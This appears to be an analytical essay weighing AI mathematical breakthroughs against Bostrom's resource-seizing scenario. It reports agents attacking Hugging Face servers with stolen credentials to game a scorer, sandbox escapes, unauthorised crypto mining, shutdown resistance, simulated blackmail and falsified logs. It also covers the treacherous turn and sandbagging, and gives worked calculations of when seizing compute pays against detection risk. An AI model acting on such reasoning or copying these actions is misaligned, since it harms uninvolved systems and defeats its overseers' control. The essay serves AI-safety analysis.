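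The agents spent the following days looking for ways to deceive this imagined check. Some hoped to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concludes that the agents seemed to want to understand how the scorer worked more than to steal answers. An AI analyst classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

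| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR's staff didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. Their AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR warns that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

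The agents did take computing power. They broke into a sandbox that somebody had rented from the cloud company Modal, and used it to reach the internet more easily and to prepare the attack. By 13 July they had also obtained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. These resources were useful to them for getting a passing score, which fits Bostrom's account of an instrumental goal much better than it fits a desire for machines for their own sake.

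The agents cared less about survival. They volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, often when they had little budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves. One still had a very large budget when others urged it to take part, and it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR could not determine how that experiment ended. The agent that had started the message board gave its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget so the newcomer could continue the research.

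Another agent made a calculation much like the one for the last check on a proof. It was more than 90% sure that its flag would be accepted, but it considered tampering with the scorer as well. It estimated that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin the submission in more than 20%, so it decided against it, and respect for the rules played no part in this calculation.

Agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another refused to join because it considered the activity malicious, and a third kept using stolen credentials but avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. METR found that such hesitation very rarely limited what agents did.

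The case also shows how difficult an audit can be. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, although those METR found were small and obvious tests. The analysis took about $400,000 worth of computing, roughly twenty times what it cost Epoch to try Astra once on all 68 Erdős conjectures. A small sample might have missed the attack altogether. OpenAI had started at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 50,000, the 700 attackers made up 1.4% of them, and someone reading 100 transcripts at random would have found none of the attackers with probability

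0.986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.24

or about one time in four.

One of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. But METR did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

A model working on a very hard conjecture is in a similar position to the agents with impossible tasks, because honest work may never earn a passing score. A sound proof checker can keep a false proof from passing, but it does less to protect other people's computers. The Hugging Face agents responded to a check they thought was strict by attacking the systems around it.

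### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The clearest report of an agent diverting computing power to make money concerns ROME, built by a team linked to Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the servers training ROME. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn digital money.

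The developers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. When the alerts recurred across several runs, the developers compared the alert times with their training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and they found in the logs that ROME had started the actions that produced it. They report that ROME opened a remote-access connection to an outside address and used graphics processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its assigned tasks didn't require them.

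Three months later, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) both described only an attempt to mine, despite the Axios headline. The developers write that ROME actually diverted computing from training, but they give no amount of computing or money and don't say who would have received the proceeds. Without that information, nobody can establish that ROME made any money, let alone that it made money for itself.

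Semafor connects the case with the theory of convergent instrumental goals. The developers suggest something similar by calling the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training an agent to use tools. But an instrumental action has to help with some goal, and they also state that the mining was unnecessary for the task. ROME might have had another goal that money would help it achieve. It might also have repeated a pattern from its training data, or run code without representing the effects as earning money. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

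ROME's mining also took processors away from its assigned task, whereas the agent in the Riemann scenario would gather processors to work on its proof. The case would closely match Bostrom's argument if ROME had planned to spend the proceeds on more computing for its task, but its developers report no such plan.

They responded by collecting examples of unsafe behaviour and building tasks with hidden security risks. They then produced model solutions that avoided the risks, to use in later training.

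### What each agent was after

Yudkowsky thought that serious oversights would first appear as harmless failures in the laboratory, but the incidents differ considerably in what the agents were seeking and how much harm they did.

| Case | What the model sought | Did it serve the assigned task? | Kind of run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's shutdown experiments | Time to finish | Yes, but it prevented a shutdown | Sandboxed | Three models resisted in 88–95% of runs; clear instructions greatly reduced this |
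| Claude 4 and the supervisor | Survival | Unclear | Simulated, with fictional emails | Claude threatened blackmail |
| OpenAI's model and the speedrun | Access to a public site | Yes by the contest's rules, but against OpenAI's instructions | Sandboxed, until it got out | It published its result |
| OpenAI's model and the private solutions | A score, through access to answers | It might have raised the score without solving the problem | Connected to the evaluation system | A scanner blocked the first attempt; final result undisclosed |
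| OpenAI's model and other machines | Access, perhaps computing | OpenAI saw no good reason for it | Connected | It entered some of its user's machines but none of other employees' |
| Hugging Face | A score, with access and computing as means | It served the score but broke the task's rules | Sandboxed, with a route out | About 700 agents joined the attack |
| ROME | Computing, perhaps money | No | Sandboxed training, with a route out | The firewall raised alerts; amounts undisclosed |

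"Time" describes the first row better than "survival", because the models still had problems to solve and allowed shutdown once the instructions clearly gave it priority. The row could also count as survival, since a model that avoids shutdown keeps running.

In the blackmail experiment and the shutdown experiments, including DeepMind's and BlueDot's, researchers controlled the conditions, so they could repeat a test and measure how often a behaviour occurred. OpenAI and ROME's developers described incidents after something had gone wrong. Such reports can prove that a behaviour happens, but not how common it is. There is even less evidence about models working on mathematics. OpenAI's long-horizon model proved a famous theorem and has broken several of its limits, but whether it stayed within its limits while working on the theorem is unknown.

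## Does the models' record count against the scenario?

After Alpöge released his proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Miners took canaries underground because poisonous gas overcame the birds first, so he meant the proof is an early warning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the remark in full. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compares the news to a private company announcing it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons-grade uranium is 90% enriched, so the company's product isn't immediately deadly, but the same process might soon produce something that is.

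Physics determines that most of the work of enriching uranium for a weapon is done by the time it reaches 15%. Nobody has established a similar relation between an AI's ability to prove theorems and its ability to overpower people. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

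This disagreement is about ability, but the thought experiment is mainly about goals. It uses the hypothesis as an example of a harmless request, and paperclips would work equally well. The wiki entry on the scenario, edited by alexvermeer and others, classes it as a "failure of Friendliness" and groups it with other errors about subgoals and misread instructions. The proof could therefore be a good or poor warning of dangerous ability whether or not Bostrom's argument about goals is right.

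The evidence that people had long treated the proof as a warning sign is also more limited than Yudkowsky implies. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, who later helped check Alpöge's proof, as saying in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet". Häggström had remembered a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as another example, but found that it was about a different problem, P versus NP. Neither Yudkowsky's 2001 passage nor Bostrom's 2014 passage presents a proof as a sign that disaster is near.

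### Did a harmless proof refute it?

No published response found for this report calls the scenario refuted outright, but a sceptic could make a reasonable case that it has been. People worried about AI chose the example themselves, decades ahead, so the sceptic can't be accused of picking an easy one. Someone then made a request very close to the one in the story and received a correct answer, and no catastrophe followed.

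This is a good argument against anyone who forecast that the first machine to prove a great theorem would seize the world's resources, but Yudkowsky did not forecast that. In December 2024 he advised people to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the hypothesis, because they would predictably get that news later, "if we're not all dead before then". That condition makes sense only if he thought people might live to hear the news.

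His advice also implies that people who expected the proof shouldn't learn much from its arrival. Zvi reports feeling only a small lurch, because earlier results had changed his mind. Most forecasters had much more to revise. A few days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 2035. According to Understanding AI, forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. When somebody asked Claude about a 40-day period, it put the chance at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

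These forecasts were about when a proof would come. Their failure is evidence that people underestimate how fast AI progresses, but it has no direct bearing on how a model behaves while it works.

The canary claim can be tested separately if somebody attaches a date to it. Yudkowsky speaks only of the "unpredictably immediate future". Häggström is more definite and thinks the best AIs may be capable enough at AI research within months to start improving themselves in a rapid cycle. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions that many of the smartest people he knows expect this, and the end of the known world, in 12 to 18 months. If nothing of the kind has begun by the start of 2028, the proof will look like a poor warning sign.

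### Was the story ever about systems like this one?

Gary Marcus has a different reason for calm. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he calls the result amazing but stresses that Alpöge guided the work extensively. As far as he can tell, current AI couldn't have done it alone. He argues that a machine with general human-level intelligence wouldn't have needed the mathematician, so the proof doesn't show that such a machine exists. On this view, Bostrom's agent, which plans everything from proving lemmas to conquering planets, is a different kind of system from current AI. Drexler had reached a similar conclusion before any of these results, because he expected useful AI to consist largely of services with bounded tasks.

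Claude's failure in August gives Marcus some support. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude instead raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Three months later, with Alpöge choosing the direction, it helped solve the problem. But the model may have improved in between, so Alpöge's guidance may not explain the whole difference. By OpenAI's account, nearly all of its October results came from one agent answering one prompt, so expert guidance can't be essential to hard mathematics in general.

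Marcus had already responded to those results in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026). He thought OpenAI's system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and machine-made training data "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that outsiders couldn't tell which, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the system's design nor how often it failed. The complaint is fair, but it is a reason to be uncertain about what the models can do elsewhere, not to be confident that they can do little.

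Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* proposes a boundary between fields that rely on deduction and those that rely on experiment. Theoretical computer science is as deductive as mathematics, and AI has produced a series of major results there too. In physics, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Even a better attempt would eventually need an experiment to choose between consistent theories. The same applies to computronium. Nobody has built the machinery to turn a planet into computers, and an AI trying to build it would probably have to test materials and repair failed prototypes, however good it was at mathematics.

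Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, holds nearly the opposite view. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* summarises his argument, which starts with OpenAI's o3, a model that began to do extremely well on AIME, the school competition, in December 2024. Wang considers the hardest AIME problems more intellectually demanding than everyday engineering, coding or business. In his post, which Hindustan Times quotes in *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he writes that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". Over the two years after o3's results, he says, developers supplied the specialised knowledge and practical skills that models still lacked, and the models became strong at coding and cybersecurity. He expects this to happen again at a higher level.

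The history Wang describes is some evidence that skill in mathematics comes before skill in other work. It is weaker evidence that mathematical skill produces the other skills, since developers were deliberately training models for coding and computer use at the same time. Wang also measures difficulty by how hard a task is for people. He calls the atomic bomb a homework problem compared with the Riemann hypothesis, but much of the work went into factories that made the uranium and plutonium, and cleverer physicists would still have needed those factories. He accepts something like this when he lists "experimentation" among the remaining hurdles.

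Others have suggested that the hypothesis was settled early because it was easier than people thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, who grants this but adds that more efficient ways of building AI may also turn out to be easier to find than expected. This reply works only if the two kinds of problem are similar. They are similar in one respect, since a computer can quickly score many attempts to improve a program, just as Lean can check a proof. But scoring is slower and more expensive when each attempt requires training a large new model.

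Which skills carry over matters for the Riemann scenario. An AI that can't plan a wedding could still take over other people's servers, because that requires skill with software, and coding is inside the boundary that Understanding AI draws. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture also escaped a sandbox. The argument that the scenario never applied to language models therefore fails for small-scale theft of computing power, though it is much more convincing for the conversion of the planets.

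Each side can protect its view by changing what counts as a test. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), Häggström describes a fellow researcher who denied, within a week of the proof, that AI can be creative, because no AI had posed a question as important as the hypothesis. Häggström replies that a question takes years to become that prestigious, and that AI has been able to do independent research in mathematics for less than a year. People who fear AI can also change the test, by deciding after every harmless success that the system was too weak for the scenario to apply. To justify that, they need a reason to expect a weak system to behave well.

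### An agent too weak to try

A simple calculation provides one. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that an AI cares only about settling the Riemann hypothesis and has a 60% chance of doing so within its budget. Seizing more computers would raise its chance to 95%, but there is a 50% risk that people would stop it, in which case it would get no answer. Its chance of success if it seizes the computers is

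0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475

or 47.5%. That is less than 60%, so the AI stays within its budget. It has no respect for the limit, but its operators see exactly what they would see if it did.

If r is the risk of being stopped, seizing the computers pays when

(1 − r) × 0.95 > 0.60

which means that r must be below about 37%. An AI that became better at avoiding detection and reduced the risk to 10% would have an 85.5% chance of success by taking the machines, so it would take them. Its goal would be the same as before. This is why a peaceful record up to 2026 can't refute Bostrom's claim about an agent that nobody is able to stop.

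The calculation doesn't explain every clean record, however. If the AI had only a 5% chance of success within its budget, seizing the computers would be worthwhile even at a 90% risk of being stopped, since its chance would rise to 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%. We should therefore expect a weak agent with a nearly hopeless task and no other concerns to misbehave, often clumsily and visibly.

An AI that can act in stages would also do the permitted work first and seize computers only if that failed. If the permitted work succeeds in 60% of cases, seized computers would let the AI solve another 35%, and people stop the seizure half the time, its overall chance of success is 60% plus half of 35%, or 77.5%. Failed runs are therefore the best place to look for resource-seeking, but companies rarely publish them. Claude's August attempt is a partial exception, since Anthropic released one agent's annotated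 record.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this pattern quite well. Some of their tasks were probably impossible by permitted means, and they turned to other people's systems even though they risked disqualification. Their behaviour doesn't prove that they were maximising anything, but it shows that an AI can exceed its limits even when it is too weak to escape control.

### The treacherous turn

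In the calculation above, the AI behaves well because it expects to do worse by misbehaving. On pages 116 to 119 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that also behaves well to improve its position. In his example, developers keep an AI in a sandbox and let it out only if it cooperates. An AI with harmful goals that was intelligent enough could foresee this and would cooperate to get released. Friendly and unfriendly AIs both benefit from cooperating in the sandbox, so the developers can't tell from an AI's cooperation which kind they have.

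Testing its abilities may not help either. Bostrom suggests that such an AI might fail hard tests on purpose, to avoid alarming anyone before it is strong enough. Programmers could secretly inspect its internal workings, but a sufficiently clever AI might suspect this and adjust its thinking. In what he calls the treacherous turn, the AI cooperates while it is weak, and more reliably as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win.

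Bostrom imagines a society that has watched automation improve for years. Early systems cause accidents, smarter ones cause fewer, and people reasonably conclude that smarter systems are safer. That is true of every system they have seen, but not of the first one that could defeat them, because that system no longer benefits from cooperating.

The turn doesn't always require deceit. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful. Later it becomes intelligent enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more reliably. The AI hid nothing earlier, when it had no better method. An AI whose only goal was a proof might be honest in the same way until it learned how to acquire a lot of hardware safely.

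This theory seems compatible with anything a model does. If a model takes more than people gave it, that counts as instrumental convergence, and if it doesn't, it may be waiting. A theory that no observation could count against gives people no reason to believe it.

That objection is right that good behaviour is weak evidence of what an AI would do with more power if the AI knows it is being tested and has good reasons to pass. But the theory also has implications for weaker systems. To carry out a planned turn, an AI must have goals that conflict with its developers' wishes, understand its situation, and conceal both for a long time. These traits are unlikely to appear together and fully formed. If training often produces such goals, some models should have them before they can hide them well. Those models would try to turn too early, leave traces, or write down what they were doing.

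Visible failures by weak systems would therefore be evidence for the theory, so a long absence of such failures must be evidence against it. Anyone who calls the Hugging Face attack a warning shot should accept that years of well-audited runs without an attack would have been reassuring. That evidence would be strongest if the models had many chances to gain by misbehaving and people examined the records closely.

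The failures so far match only parts of Bostrom's account. The Hugging Face agents looked for ways to deceive a check they expected, and such concealment is one of the abilities the theory requires. But they were trying to score well on a single test, and METR could read their plans in their private reasoning. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture disguised an action from a security scanner but told its user it was doing so, which is a poor match for an AI patiently hiding its aims.

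### What a clean run is worth

A second calculation, also using invented probabilities, compares two hypotheses about a model. One is that it is restrained and normally keeps to its limits. The other is that it is acquisitive and takes more whenever that looks useful.

In a sealed run, where the model can only write text, it will take no computers on either hypothesis. Good conduct has a probability of 1 in both cases, so observing it changes nothing. In an open run, with a network and credentials within reach, suppose that a restrained model behaves well with probability 0.95, since it may still make mistakes. An acquisitive model does so with probability 0.30, perhaps because it doesn't notice the opportunity or thinks the risk too great. The ratio is

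0.95 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.2

so a clean open run favours restraint by about 3 to 1. Somebody who began with even odds would now be about 76% confident that the model is restrained.

| What people learn | Probability if restrained | Probability if acquisitive | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breach in a sealed run | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| No breach in an open run | 0.95 | 0.30 | Restraint, about 3 to 1 |
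| No breach in a run that had an even chance of being open | 0.975 | 0.65 | Restraint, 1.5 to 1 |
| A breach in an open run | 0.05 | 0.70 | Acquisitiveness, 14 to 1 |

With these numbers, one breach outweighs two clean open runs, which together favour restraint by only about 10 to 1. Even that figure assumes the runs are independent, but two runs of the same model on similar tasks may both be clean for the same reason, such as a firewall that neither could have passed.

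Alpöge's proof belongs at best in the third row, because nobody outside the project knows what Claude could reach. There is also no public report that the run was clean, just no report of a breach. If there were a 50% chance that Anthropic would disclose a breach, the ratio would fall from 1.5 to about 1.2. Other invented numbers would give a different ratio, but no plausible ones would make the lack of a reported breach in an unexamined run strong evidence.

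Neither hypothesis in the table describes an AI that is planning a treacherous turn. Such an AI might behave well in open runs as reliably as a restrained one. If so, the ratio between those two would be 1 however many runs people watched. To tell them apart, researchers would need other evidence, such as a reliable reading of a model's aims from its internal workings.

The proof is better evidence about cheating. Lean's kernel has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws to "prove" something false. He sees no sign that this happened, and notes that several AI results have had to be withdrawn, but so far none that had a Lean certificate. The people who examined Alpöge's code found no tricks, so Claude very probably did the task it was given instead of fooling the scorer. But their checks can't show whose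 computers it used.

### Judging the four readings

The record refutes the forecast that the first systems to prove great theorems will seize resources on a catastrophic scale. An AI helped to prove a theorem as great as any, and no catastrophe followed. That forecast does not appear in the texts that present the scenario, so the refutation mostly affects people who took the story literally.

The models' record does not count against the conditional claim, which is about an agent that cares only about the answer and that nobody can stop. People could have stopped Claude, and nobody has shown that it met any of the other conditions. At present, only an argument could refute the claim. It is nearly true by construction, because its conditions remove every reason the agent might have for leaving the planets alone. It is still an open question whether extra hardware would always improve the agent's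 chances of finding the answer, even slightly.

The record is mixed on the agency claim, which holds that any system able to solve very hard problems will be an agent steering the world towards its goals. OpenAI describes single agents answering single prompts, and those models apparently finished their proofs and stopped, which makes the claim less plausible. But they can do more than mathematics, unlike the system Ngo imagined in his debate with Yudkowsky. Developers use closely related models to operate computers, and those have pursued a score for days across several companies' systems. A great theorem-prover with no other skills would count strongly against the claim, but nobody has built one yet. AlphaProof comes closest, but its best-known results are on problems for school students.

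The warning about what people leave out when they specify a task has held up best. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI rewarded agents for capturing a flag without checking how they had captured it, and about 700 agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test. The case has the same structure as the scenario: a bounded task, an unbounded search for ways to complete it, and harm to bystanders that was not any agent's goal. The damage was many orders of magnitude smaller, and people stopped the attack.

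The incident was worse than Bostrom's scenario in one respect. Bostrom's AI destroys what nobody thought to mention, whereas some of the agents in the incident knew they were breaking the rules and continued. Palisade's shutdown tests are more encouraging, because clear instructions almost eliminated resistance in two of the three models that resisted most. Adding the missing instruction sometimes works, at least for a model given a simple task and an explicit order of priorities.
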